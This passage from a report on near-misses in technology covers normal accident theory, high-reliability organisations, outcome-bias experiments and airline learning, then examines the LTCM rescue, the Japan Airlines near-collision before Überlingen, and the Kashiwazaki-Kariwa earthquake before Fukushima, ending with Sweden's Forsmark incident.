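The theory also gives no accident rate. Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near-accidents at American reactors before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more in the next five years. Only about 35 of the industry's 500 reactor-years had been at reactors as large as Three Mile Island's, so the industry's record was weak evidence about the newer plants. That caution was sensible in 1984, but the much longer record since then has weakened it.

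### Did Three Mile Island fit the theory?

MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) said that Chernobyl, which happened two years after Perrow's book came out, had borne out his warnings perfectly, as had the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger space shuttle disaster and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Perrow disagreed, because he defined a normal accident as one that happens to people who are doing their best. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he attributed Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez and the 2011 Fukushima disaster to managers who had not tried hard enough to be safe. In his view, complexity and coupling had made these disasters worse but had not caused them.

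Three Mile Island was therefore one of the few major accidents left to support the theory, and the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that it did not fit either. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001), he attributed the accident to management failures, especially failures to pass on information. He suspected that Perrow mainly wanted to stop people from blaming the operators, and pointed out that blaming management does this equally well. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, he also complained that Perrow's concepts were poorly defined, covered very few accidents and gave policymakers little to work with.

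Perrow and Hopkins disagree most about whether anyone could have recognised the warnings before the accident. Perrow thought warnings became obvious only afterwards. Power companies were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the agency had no reasonable way to analyse them. The manager at Babcock & Wilcox who let Dunn's memo sit insisted that communication had not failed and that the matter had been a low priority.

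Hopkins is more convincing than Perrow on Three Mile Island, because Dunn's memo was a specific warning from one of the manufacturer's own senior engineers, not one report among 2,000. But Perrow is right that a company that receives many alarming memos needs some way to rank them, and better communication alone would not have provided one.

### Organisations that seldom fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley wanted to know how some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and electricity grids, and called them high-reliability organisations.

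Their findings challenge the last step of Perrow's argument. Aircraft carriers normally run on strict rank, but even a junior sailor on the flight deck can stop a landing that looks unsafe. Control can therefore be central most of the time and local in an emergency. In 1999 the psychologist Karl Weick and two colleagues listed five habits of such organisations, which worry constantly about failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to front-line work, prepare to recover from mistakes, and let the people who know most about a problem make the decisions. Weick expected them to treat a near-miss as a failure that happened to end well, so any such organisation should read it as a warning.

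Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which should have been an easy case for the optimists. The armed forces gave safety a high priority, had plenty of money for extra safeguards and could discipline their staff, and no weapon had ever exploded by accident. If even they kept having close calls, Perrow's pessimism would look more reasonable.

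Sagan found many near-misses in formerly classified archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. Because of a wiring mistake, the alarm that sounded at Volk Field in Wisconsin was the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop them.

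In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. Sagan devotes a chapter to this accident because the bomber was a safeguard. It circled above the base's missile-warning radar so that, if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether the base still existed. If the aircraft had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once, just as they would in a Soviet attack. The extra safeguard had created a new way to start a war by mistake, as Perrow's fourth step would suggest.

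Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. He also found that the armed forces often learned little from close calls, partly because the people who reported on them had reasons to make them look harmless. But in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) noted that a reader could take the same stories as proof that the weapons were well defended.

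Thule is partly reassuring. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion because engineers had designed the bombs to prevent one in such a crash. Volk Field is much less reassuring, because a man in a car made up for a wiring error.

Leveson and colleagues, some of them engineers, thought both schools had mistakenly judged whole industries instead of particular designs. Perrow put aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, although both have very low accident rates. He ranked mining lower, although it has killed many people. Perrow had admitted in a footnote that a low accident rate might have influenced how complex a system seemed. The high-reliability researchers had studied systems with a lot of slack. Air traffic control, for example, is safe largely because its designers keep aircraft well apart and divide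 the sky into sectors, so a mistake in one place seldom spreads.

They also answered Perrow's fourth step. Redundancy does add complexity, but engineers can often remove a hazard instead of adding another safeguard against it. Whether an accident was inevitable therefore depends on what the designers chose to build.

The sociologist John Downer added another explanation in 2011, based on a 1988 Aloha Airlines flight. About 18 feet of the cabin roof tore off a Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the crew landed with everyone else. Engineers had good grounds to believe that a crack in the skin would open a small flap and let the pressure out safely, but they were wrong. Downer called such failures epistemic accidents because they come from a reasonable but false belief about how a machine behaves. They are as hard to prevent as the accidents Perrow described,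 but engineers can learn much more from them, because each one exposes a specific false belief that may affect other aircraft of the same design. On this view, near-misses are most informative while a technology is new.

### The same account, opposite conclusions

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave the same two studies on whether the death penalty deters murder to 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. One study supported a deterrent effect and the other contradicted it. The students found fault mainly with the study that contradicted their view, and both groups said afterwards that they were more convinced of their position.

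Plous (1991), in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, applied this idea to near-misses. In three studies, supporters and opponents of a technology read identical accounts of a breakdown that had not led to catastrophe. Supporters focused on the safeguards that had worked and afterwards thought a catastrophe was less likely, while opponents focused on the breakdown and thought one was more likely.

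This is not necessarily irrational, since the two observers in the calculation at the start of this report also moved apart after the same event, but that calculation doesn't fit the opponents Plous studied well. People who distrust a technology presumably expect it to break down often, so one more breakdown should hardly surprise them, and they should be somewhat encouraged that the safeguards held. They would have reason to become more worried only if they had been surer that the safeguards were weak than that breakdowns were common. Each side dwelt on the half of the story that suited it, so it is more likely that people were simply defending what they already thought.

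The change in opinion may be smaller than it looks. When Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the death penalty experiment in 1993, people again said that their views had hardened, but their views before and after differed little. Boscarino (2016) reports a similar result from a survey of 2,544 American adults. Those who read a passage that mentioned Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima were not significantly more negative about nuclear power than those who read one that did not.

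### When luck looks like skill

Most people have no strong view about most technologies. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University studied how such people react to near-misses. For their 2008 paper, *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, they asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager, who was short of time, had skipped a review and had not investigated a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the spacecraft was lost.

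All three managers had made the same decisions, but the lucky manager got about the same ratings as the successful one and much better ratings than the one who lost the spacecraft. NASA's own staff also showed this outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out.

In a second experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that could wreck it. Dillon and Tinsley showed everybody the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier storms the rover had survived. That group was more willing to drive. They argued that the same calculated risk felt smaller to people who had read about the escapes. Feeling safer would be a mistake if the failure data were reliable. But in real life people often have good reason to doubt such figures, and then a run of escapes is some evidence that the figures are too high.

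Expertise did not remove the effect in the team's work on hurricanes either. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters chose how much insurance to buy. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that people in both groups bought less if they had already escaped a hurricane by chance, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate.

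A small change in the story turned reassurance into alarm. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared near-misses that looked like disasters that did not occur with those that looked like disasters that almost happened. In one version of the hurricane story, earlier storms had left the participant's home undamaged. In another, the home was also undamaged, but a tree had crushed the neighbour's car. People who read about the tree took more precautions, while those who read only about the undamaged home took fewer than people with no near-miss. The same pattern appeared with Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

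The team calls reassuring near-misses "resilient" and alarming ones "vulnerable". In *How near misses*, Dillon-Merrill (2020) argues that people with different experiences will judge the same official statistics differently, so the accompanying story can matter as much as the figures. A company that says its safeguards held and a campaigner who describes what nearly happened therefore both supply the detail that changes how people read the near-miss.

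People also differ in which kind of near-miss they tend to see. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire that measures this tendency. The questionnaire started with 21 questions and was cut to ten after a trial with 298 people recruited online. The scores helped predict how people would respond to a new disaster scenario.

Other experiments varied the cause of the near-miss. *Public Response to a Near-Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario* (2018) described, in three stages, a reactor losing its cooling water. The cause was software in some versions and something outside the plant, such as a cyberattack, in others. People were more worried when the cause came from outside, and when nobody could rule out a later leak. Officials faced similar uncertainty the weekend after Three Mile Island, when they could not say whether the hydrogen bubble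 was dangerous.

How people imagine an accident could have been avoided also influences what they want done about it. *Counterfactual thinking about accidents* reports three studies in which people thought about what might have prevented an accident. They usually imagined someone acting differently, and then recommended changing the staff rather than the equipment or the organisation. Thomas Pigford reasoned the same way when he defended the equipment at Three Mile Island, but one could equally imagine that accident being avoided by a light that showed the valve's true position.

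Most experiments on near-misses come from one small group of researchers, but work on private pilots provides some independent support. In *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, Dolan (2019) reports that pilots may draw the wrong conclusions from close calls because of outcome bias and hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one could have predicted what happened.

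### What airlines learned

Participants in an experiment spend a few minutes on an imaginary problem and face no consequences if they are wrong. Airlines have much more at stake, and they employ people to challenge reassuring conclusions. Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management* describes flight safety investigators who spend their days reading brief reports of minor incidents from crews and engineers, looking for signs of more serious problems. If such organisations behaved like the participants, near-misses should have little effect on safety unless the danger was obvious.

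Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, checked this against the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They compared each airline with its own record at other times, so that differences in size or type of business would not distort the result. Airlines had fewer accidents after accidents of their own or at other airlines. They also improved after near-misses, but only those with obvious signs of danger.

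Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines took incidents such as a fire on board or ice on the wings seriously because these had caused crashes before. They paid less attention to incidents that had not yet caused one, such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been standing still. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Madsen says airlines still pay more attention to near-misses than any other industry does. Madsen suggested that they look for events they once considered unacceptable but now see so often that they think of them as normal.

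Some of the apparent learning from an airline's own accidents could be chance, because an airline tends to do better after an unusually bad year even if it changes nothing. That objection does not apply to what airlines learned from one another. Some of the improvement may also have come from obeying the FAA, since regulators are more likely to issue new rules about fires and ice than about a rolling aircraft. Still, the pattern closely matches the experiments, which suggests that professional investigators reduce the bias towards reassurance without removing it.

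### How one reading comes to prevail

In public life, unlike in an experiment, people compete to supply the version of the story that others hear. Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell called these struggles framing contests and examined 15 of them in "Crisis exploitation" (2009). Someone involved in a crisis can deny that anything unusual has happened, present the event as a threat to arrangements that deserve protection, or use it to argue that those arrangements were wrong all along. People dispute both how serious the event was and who caused it. Officials can lose their jobs while their policies survive, or the reverse.

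The three political scientists expected critics to do more damage when the cause lay within the government's control, when the leaders had long been in office, and when politicians rather than experts ran the main inquiry. Their cases were all events that people already regarded as crises, so we can learn less from them about near-misses that officials successfully dismissed as routine, which few people remember. The sides in such contests draw on Gamson and Modigliani's packages, because an account spreads more easily if people already know the story it resembles.

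In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied what happens when an event does get attention. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm later, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. A near-miss can meet this definition, but only if outsiders hear about it. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 could not be a focusing event because hardly anyone outside the industry knew what it meant.

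Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that attention alone changed little. Earthquakes led to more policy change than hurricanes because engineers and seismologists had organised to press for it. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and it passed a law the following year. This suggests that the warning reading prevails with lawmakers when an organised group has a remedy ready. Browns Ferry fits this fairly well, since critics had a clear demand that cables be separated, and regulators eventually met it.

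Downer's "Disowning Fukushima" (2014) explains how the reassuring reading can survive even a disaster. The meltdowns did little harm to the credibility of official estimates that such accidents were extremely unlikely. Defenders of the estimates used four arguments, and people had already used versions of all four after Three Mile Island.

| Downer's name for it | The argument | A version from Three Mile Island |
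|---|---|---|
| Interpretive defence | The estimate was right if you understand it properly | Experts had said a public disaster was unlikely, and there was none |
| Relevance defence | Other plants are different | Perrow complained that investigators had singled out one company |
| Compliance defence | The estimate was sound, but people broke the rules | Babcock & Wilcox blamed the operators |
| Redemption defence | The estimate was wrong, but we have fixed the problem | The Nuclear Energy Institute credits INPO with steady improvement |

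Any of these four arguments can be true. The operators did turn down the pumps, and training did improve. But an industry that can always choose one of the four will never have to admit that its estimates are unreliable, just as Perrow could always say that luck had prevented something worse. Both sides would find it harder to defend their position whatever happened if engineers wrote down in advance which equipment and human actions an estimate relied on.

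## 1998–2011: three near-misses that were followed by disasters

In September 1998 a large American hedge fund almost collapsed. In January 2001 two Japanese airliners almost collided, and in July 2007 an earthquake shook a Japanese nuclear plant much harder than its designers had planned for. Each near-miss preceded a disaster of the same general kind: the financial crisis of 2008, a mid-air collision over Germany in 2002 and the Fukushima accident of 2011. Only the collision closely repeated the earlier failure. The financial crisis and Fukushima both had important causes that the near-misses had not revealed, although people now cite all three near-misses as warnings that the authorities should have heeded.

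### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and the very rich. Its partners looked for similar investments whose prices had drifted unusually far apart, and bet that the gap would close. For example, McDonough (1998), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress that if corporate bonds looked cheap compared with government bonds, the fund would buy corporate bonds and bet against government bonds. LTCM made about 40% a year in 1995 and 1996.

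Such gaps are small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to make them worth betting on. Suppose a fund has $4 of its own, borrows $96 and buys $100 of bonds. Its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital, is 25 to 1. If the bonds gain 1%, the fund makes $1, which is 25% of its capital before interest. If they lose 4%, its capital is gone. If they lose 2%, it has $98 of bonds and $2 of capital, so its leverage rises to 49 to 1. To get back to 25 to 1, it must sell $48 of bonds, almost half of what it owns, while prices are falling.

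LTCM began 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital. On 17 August Russia devalued the ruble and stopped paying some of its debts, and investors around the world sold risky assets. The gaps that LTCM had expected to close widened in almost every market at once. The fund was mostly making the same bet in different places, though its partners had thought their bets were spread across many countries. By the end of August the fund had $2.3 billion of capital and more than $125 billion of assets, a ratio of about 54 to 1.

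The fund also held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. A farmer, for example, can use one to fix the price of corn before the harvest (Jickling, 2003, *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*). LTCM's derivatives had a face value of more than $1 trillion, though face value greatly overstates what the parties can lose. LTCM had made most of these contracts privately rather than on an exchange, so outsiders could not see its total position. More than 75 firms did business with the fund, and each knew only its own dealings. Most held collateral against the fund's losses so far, but not against the further losses they would suffer if they all had to sell at once.

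On 22 September McDonough's staff invited the biggest creditors to the New York Fed. The next morning an outside group offered to buy the fund's whole portfolio, but the deal had fallen through by lunchtime. That evening, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. McDonough stressed that the rescue had used no public money and that nobody had pressured the firms. He had feared that a default would stop some credit markets from working for a day or longer. He said he might not have stepped in if markets had been calmer.

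Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave the reassuring reading to a House committee on 1 October, in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management* (1998). He was struck by how few episodes like LTCM's there had been in five years. He called the funds' lenders the first line of defence, because they would lose money if a fund failed, and bank supervisors the second. He accepted that LTCM's lenders had not examined it properly, but treated this as an exception. He argued that if the United States regulated hedge funds directly, the boldest funds would move abroad and regulators would know even less about them.

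Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees exchange-traded derivatives. At the same hearing, she called the episode a "wakeup call" (CFTC, 1998). Her staff received daily reports of LTCM's positions on American exchanges, but no federal agency received reports on its private derivatives, so nobody could say whether other funds were in the same condition. This was a good answer to Greenspan, because a short record without failures is weak evidence of safety when nobody can see how many funds have nearly failed.

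Congress sided with Greenspan. Born had suggested in May that private derivatives might need new rules, and banks and other regulators had objected strongly. In October, weeks after the rescue, Congress barred her agency from making such rules for six months, as POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* recounts.

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), then studied the affair. In April 1999 Greenspan and Born both signed its first report, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, agreeing on more of the warning than their testimony had suggested. The group said that excessive borrowing was not limited to hedge funds, since the five largest investment banks had an average leverage of 27 to 1.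 It wanted hedge funds to publish more about their risks and banks to check their borrowers better. It decided against regulating the funds directly, but listed stronger measures to consider if these steps failed. It also remarked that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time". Banks had tightened their terms for hedge funds after the rescue but were already relaxing them seven months later.

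In October 1999 Congress's auditors wrote in *Long-Term Capital Management* that regulators still watched one firm or one market at a time and paid too little attention to the links between them.

The Working Group's second report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), appeared in November, after Born had left office. In it, her successor joined Greenspan in recommending that Congress remove most private derivatives between sophisticated parties from the CFTC's authority. Senator Richard Lugar, who had helped to request the study, told a Senate hearing that he had wanted it because of both the turmoil of 1998 and the CFTC's hints that it might regulate these contracts by itself. The near-miss therefore helped to prompt a study that recommended less regulation, although Born had read the episode as a case for more.

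Congress largely followed the second report in December 2000. Jickling's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* (2003) explains the case for the new law, which was that under the old one a court might have ruled that private derivatives were illegal futures and voided trillions of dollars of contracts. The new law also allowed clearing houses for private derivatives, in which many dealers jointly guarantee every contract so that one dealer's failure does not spread. Clearing houses would have made another LTCM less dangerous, but the law left their use up to the industry, and two years later they had made little difference to the market.

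American house prices began to fall in 2006, and by September 2008 losses on mortgages had brought down the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Some investment banks had leverage of up to 40 to 1. The insurer AIG had used private derivatives to guarantee mortgage securities without setting money aside for losses, and the government committed more than $180 billion to it. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 law "a key turning point". *Deregulation Redux*, the chapter of its report that deals with LTCM, concluded that many firms had repeated the fund's error of assuming that markets would not all fall together.

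LTCM's failure and the 2008 crisis both involved borrowing, secrecy and overconfident models, but only the 2008 crisis involved careless mortgage lending, which the Commission considered its trigger. The Commission also rejected the idea that regulators lacked the power to act. The SEC could have made investment banks hold more capital, and the Federal Reserve could have set stricter mortgage standards. Born's preferred rules might have exposed AIG's promises much earlier, but they would not have stopped banks from making bad loans.

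The rescue may have added to the danger. Greenspan acknowledged in 1998 that people take more risks if they expect help, though he thought the effect would be small. Lehman's bankruptcy lawyer, Harvey Miller, told the Commission that hedge funds had expected the Fed to save Lehman because it had helped save LTCM.

Greenspan's reading had some basis. In the autumn of 1998, companies that could no longer borrow in the markets borrowed from banks instead, and the economy avoided a slump. Greenspan called this a spare tyre. But the two sources of credit became less independent over the next decade, as commercial and investment banks merged, copied each other's business and bought similar mortgage securities. In 2008 both sources failed together. The safeguard's success in 1998 did not show that it would still work once a single shock could disable both.

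The Commission was not neutral on this. Born was one of its ten members and later wrote that it had "quite rightly" blamed weak regulation (Born, 2013). Risk.net's *FCIC report* records that only six members signed, and that the Republicans wrote two dissents that contradicted each other. According to InvestmentNews' *Government panel report is more sizzle than steak*, one listed ten causes, starting with a flood of savings from China and other countries, and the other blamed the government-backed mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac almost exclusively. The first dissent also stressed that big institutions had made the same bets with borrowed money, so even commissioners who disagreed about regulation recognised the weakness that LTCM had revealed.

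Remembering the near-miss did not protect Merrill Lynch either. Stanley O'Neal, the investment bank's finance chief in 1998, told the Commission that the experience was "indelible" because a longer panic could have ruined the firm. He later became chief executive, and under him Merrill built up $55 billion of supposedly very safe mortgage securities, on which it lost billions.

### Two Japanese airliners and the collision at Überlingen

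Large airliners carry a device that detects nearby aircraft by their radio signals. If two airliners are about to collide, their devices coordinate so that one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend. The device is meant to guard against controllers' mistakes, but it can make a collision more likely if one crew obeys it and the other does the opposite.

On 31 January 2001 a trainee controller in Japan noticed that a Japan Airlines Boeing 747, climbing out of Tokyo, was converging with one of the airline's DC-10s. He meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but gave the 747's flight number by mistake, and the 747's crew began to descend. Seconds later the planes' collision-avoidance devices told the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew obeyed, but the 747's captain kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft were descending towards the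 same point.

The pilots avoided a collision by eye. Investigators estimated that the aircraft passed 105 to 165 metres apart horizontally and 20 to 60 metres apart vertically. The 747 dived so sharply that about 100 people on board were hurt. The two aircraft carried 677 people, more than any aviation accident had ever killed. That count comes from *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012), a pilot's analysis for other pilots.

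Few people took this as proof that the system worked, but it could be read more narrowly as evidence that the equipment was sound and individuals were at fault. The devices had given both crews the right instructions, and one trainee had mixed up two flight numbers. Thomas Pigford had argued much the same about Three Mile Island. Japanese prosecutors took a similar view and charged the trainee and his supervisor with negligence. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions in 2010.

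Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission, whose job was to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, read the near-miss as a warning. Its investigators found confusion and poor training, but they also wanted to change the rules. Under American regulations, pilots were to follow the device if it contradicted a controller, but the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, had no clear rule. Fullbrook (2002) reported that the investigators wanted ICAO to give the device priority.

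They published this recommendation on 12 July 2002, nearly 18 months after the near-miss. Some accounts say Japan had already asked ICAO to act and ICAO had not done so. Either way, the international rules were still unclear on 1 July, when two aircraft approached each other at the same height and at right angles over Überlingen, in southern Germany.

The two aircraft were a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, most of them children on a school trip to Spain, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled the airspace, and it had one controller covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Part of his radar system and his main telephone lines were off for maintenance. He saw the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. The aircraft's collision-avoidance devices then instructed the Tupolev to climb and the freighter to descend. The Russian crew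 followed the controller and the freighter's crew followed their device, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German investigators at the BFU examined both the controller's mistake and the rules the pilots had to follow. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes Skyguide as the most heavily criticised party, but the investigators also faulted ICAO's ambiguous rules, which national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted differently. The Tupolev's manual told crews that a controller's instructions were the most important protection against a collision and that the device was an extra. Albright recalls that American pilots tended to blame the Russians, which he considers unfair because the international rules had not told the Russians what to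 do.

This disaster did have the same cause as the near-miss, at least in its final minute. The controllers went wrong for different reasons, but in both cases the controller's instructions conflicted with the device's, one crew followed the controller while the other followed the device, and both aircraft descended. In 2003 ICAO clearly told pilots to follow the device. Engineers later changed its software so that it can reverse its instruction to one crew if the other goes the wrong way.

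The Japanese investigators reached the right conclusion but published it after the collision. An earlier warning might have prevented the collision, though a change in ICAO's rules would not have been enough, because national regulators would have had to adopt it and airlines would have had to rewrite manuals and retrain crews. A short notice to airlines, like the one United Airlines gave its own pilots in 1974, would have been much faster.

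### The earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on Japan's west coast, had seven reactors and was the largest nuclear plant in the world. It belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also owned Fukushima Daiichi. On 16 July 2007 a magnitude 6.8 earthquake struck just offshore. *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Earthquake Japan’s Nuclear Safety Shaken to the Roots* (2007), by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, reports that four reactors shut down automatically. The other three were already off for inspection.

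The shaking at the base of the first reactor was about two and a half times the level its designers had planned for. A transformer caught fire and burned for two hours, and a little radioactive water reached the sea. But the important safety equipment survived, and operators cooled all the reactors normally.

TEPCO emphasised that the reactors had done the three things that mattered by shutting down, staying cool and containing their radioactive material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in August and found much less damage than they would have expected from such strong shaking. They credited the designers' safety margins. Engineers usually assume weaker materials and heavier loads than they expect, and they do this at several stages, so a building can often survive far more than its nominal limit.

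In *Genpatsu-Shinsai* (Ishibashi, 2003), the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi had warned of something much worse, a double disaster in which an earthquake would cause a nuclear accident and the accident would make it harder to rescue people from the earthquake. Japan had 52 large reactors along some of the most earthquake-prone coasts in the world. He thought the most dangerous were at Hamaoka, southwest of Tokyo. In 2006 he resigned from a government panel on earthquake standards for reactors because he thought its new guidelines were too weak.

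Ishibashi saw the events of July 2007 as confirmation. In *Why Worry?* (2007), he argued that Japan had built its nuclear industry during forty unusually quiet years, so the plants' good record was little evidence of how they would withstand a large earthquake. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Japanese Earthquake Triggers Faults at Nuclear Power Plant* quotes CNIC's more specific point that, in two years, three earthquakes had shaken nuclear plants harder than the "extreme design earthquake" assumed when they were built. CNIC wanted every plant closed until its owner had checked it against the new guidelines.

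Both sides had good evidence, but the reassuring evidence was about the safeguards and the warning was about how often they would be needed. The undamaged equipment showed that the buildings were stronger than their designers had claimed. The three earthquakes showed that the designers had underestimated how severe earthquakes could be. An earthquake is supposed to exceed a plant's design limit very rarely, so three in two years suggested that the experts' method for choosing the limits was flawed.

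Regulators accepted part of the warning. TEPCO had to reassess the local faults and strengthen the plant, and none of its reactors restarted until 2009. But regulators let other plants keep running during their checks, which focused on earthquake shaking.

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off Japan's east coast. At Fukushima Daiichi, the three reactors that were running shut down automatically, as the ones at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had. The earthquake cut the plant off from the power grid, and emergency diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded the site. TEPCO had planned for about 6 metres. The water disabled nearly all the generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power. All three cores melted, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

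Ishibashi was right that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster and that official estimates of the danger were too low. But his warnings had dealt mainly with shaking, and he had named a different plant as the most dangerous. In 2012 a parliamentary inquiry that included him said the earthquake might have damaged one reactor before the tsunami arrived, but Japan's new nuclear regulator rejected this in 2014. Most investigators think the safety equipment withstood the shaking, as the officials of 2007 would have expected.

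The safety margins of 2007 gave no protection against flooding. A building strong enough for one earthquake can usually survive a somewhat stronger one, perhaps with a few cracks, but a generator in a basement fails once a wave gets over the sea wall. The most relevant warning about Fukushima came from TEPCO's own engineers, who calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The company's managers asked outside experts to study the method further and did not build higher defences in the meantime.

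TEPCO did learn something useful from Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The 2007 earthquake had jammed the door of the plant's emergency office, and staff had struggled to put out the transformer fire. The company therefore stationed fire engines at Fukushima Daiichi and built an earthquake-proof emergency building there, which opened eight months before the tsunami. In 2011 staff managed the accident from that building and used the fire engines to pump water into the reactors, though they could not save the cores.

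### The cases that nobody remembers

People tell these three stories because disasters followed, so they are a poor guide to how often a reassuring reading of a near-miss turns out to be wrong.

Invented numbers make the problem clearer. Imagine 100 near-misses, after which officials are reassured 60 times and take warning 40 times.

| How officials read the near-miss | Disaster followed | No disaster followed | Share followed by disaster |
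|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 6 | 54 | 10% |
| Warning | 4 | 36 | 10% |

In this example, how officials read the warnings made no difference to the risk. A historian who studies only the ten disasters will find that officials had dismissed a warning before six of them, and may blame those dismissals. To see the mistake, the historian would need the other 90 cases, which few people write about.

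The same filter applies to the people who gave the warnings. After 2008, Born became known as a "modern-day Cassandra", in the words of Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss*. Ishibashi's reputation grew too after 2011. Someone just as alarmed about a fund or a reactor that never failed would have seemed wrong, even if the danger had been real.

Some of the forgotten cases are easy to find. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission lists four earlier occasions, in 1970, 1980, 1982 and 1987, when the Federal Reserve stepped in to calm a market. Few people treat the 1980 trouble among silver dealers as a warning of 2008. In 2005, one of the three earthquakes on CNIC's list exceeded the Onagawa plant's design limits. Onagawa was closer than Fukushima to the 2011 earthquake and faced a tsunami about as high, but it stood on higher ground and its reactors shut down safely.

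The bias can also work in the opposite direction. When officials heed a warning and prevent a disaster, there is no disaster to study, so successful warnings are as easy to forget as false alarms.

None of this affects what investigators learned about how each event happened. They could trace the conflicting instructions over Japan and over Überlingen second by second, and the two cases would be just as similar if they had been chosen at random. But we can't tell from a few memorable disasters how likely the next near-miss is to lead to one.

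### Forsmark, where no disaster followed

The loss of power at Sweden's Forsmark plant in 2006 is a useful check because people argued about it in the same terms, but nothing worse happened. On 25 July, a short circuit during work in the switchyard cut reactor 1 off from the grid. The reactor shut down, but for more than 20 minutes two of the four backup generators supplied no power. *The Forsmark incident 25th July 2006*, an analysis by KSU, the Swedish nuclear industry's training company, explains that the short circuit disturbed the plant's electrical systems more severely than their designers had allowed for. Staff had also replaced electrical parts in 2005 without testing them adequately.

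Many of the control room's instruments went dark. Nuclear Monitor's interview *Former Safety Chief Blows Whistle on Poor Safety Culture* (2006) describes 23 minutes in which the operators could not be sure what was happening in the reactor, before someone connected the two generators by hand. The interviewee, Lars-Olov Höglund, was an engineer who had once worked at Forsmark. According to *Nuclear plant faced possible meltdown* (2006), he also told reporters that only "pure luck" had prevented a meltdown, which he thought could have come within two hours.

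A spokesman for the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI) disagreed, saying in AFP's *Swedish Nuclear Shut Down Most Serious Ever* that the plant had been a long way from a serious incident. Dialogue Earth's *Nuclear plant in Sweden faced possible meltdown, says former director* reports that Forsmark's head of safety, Ingvar Berglund, conceded that the incident could have been serious but rejected comparisons with Chernobyl. Höglund complained to the Swedish newspaper Flamman that the regulators talked about what had happened rather than what could have happened.

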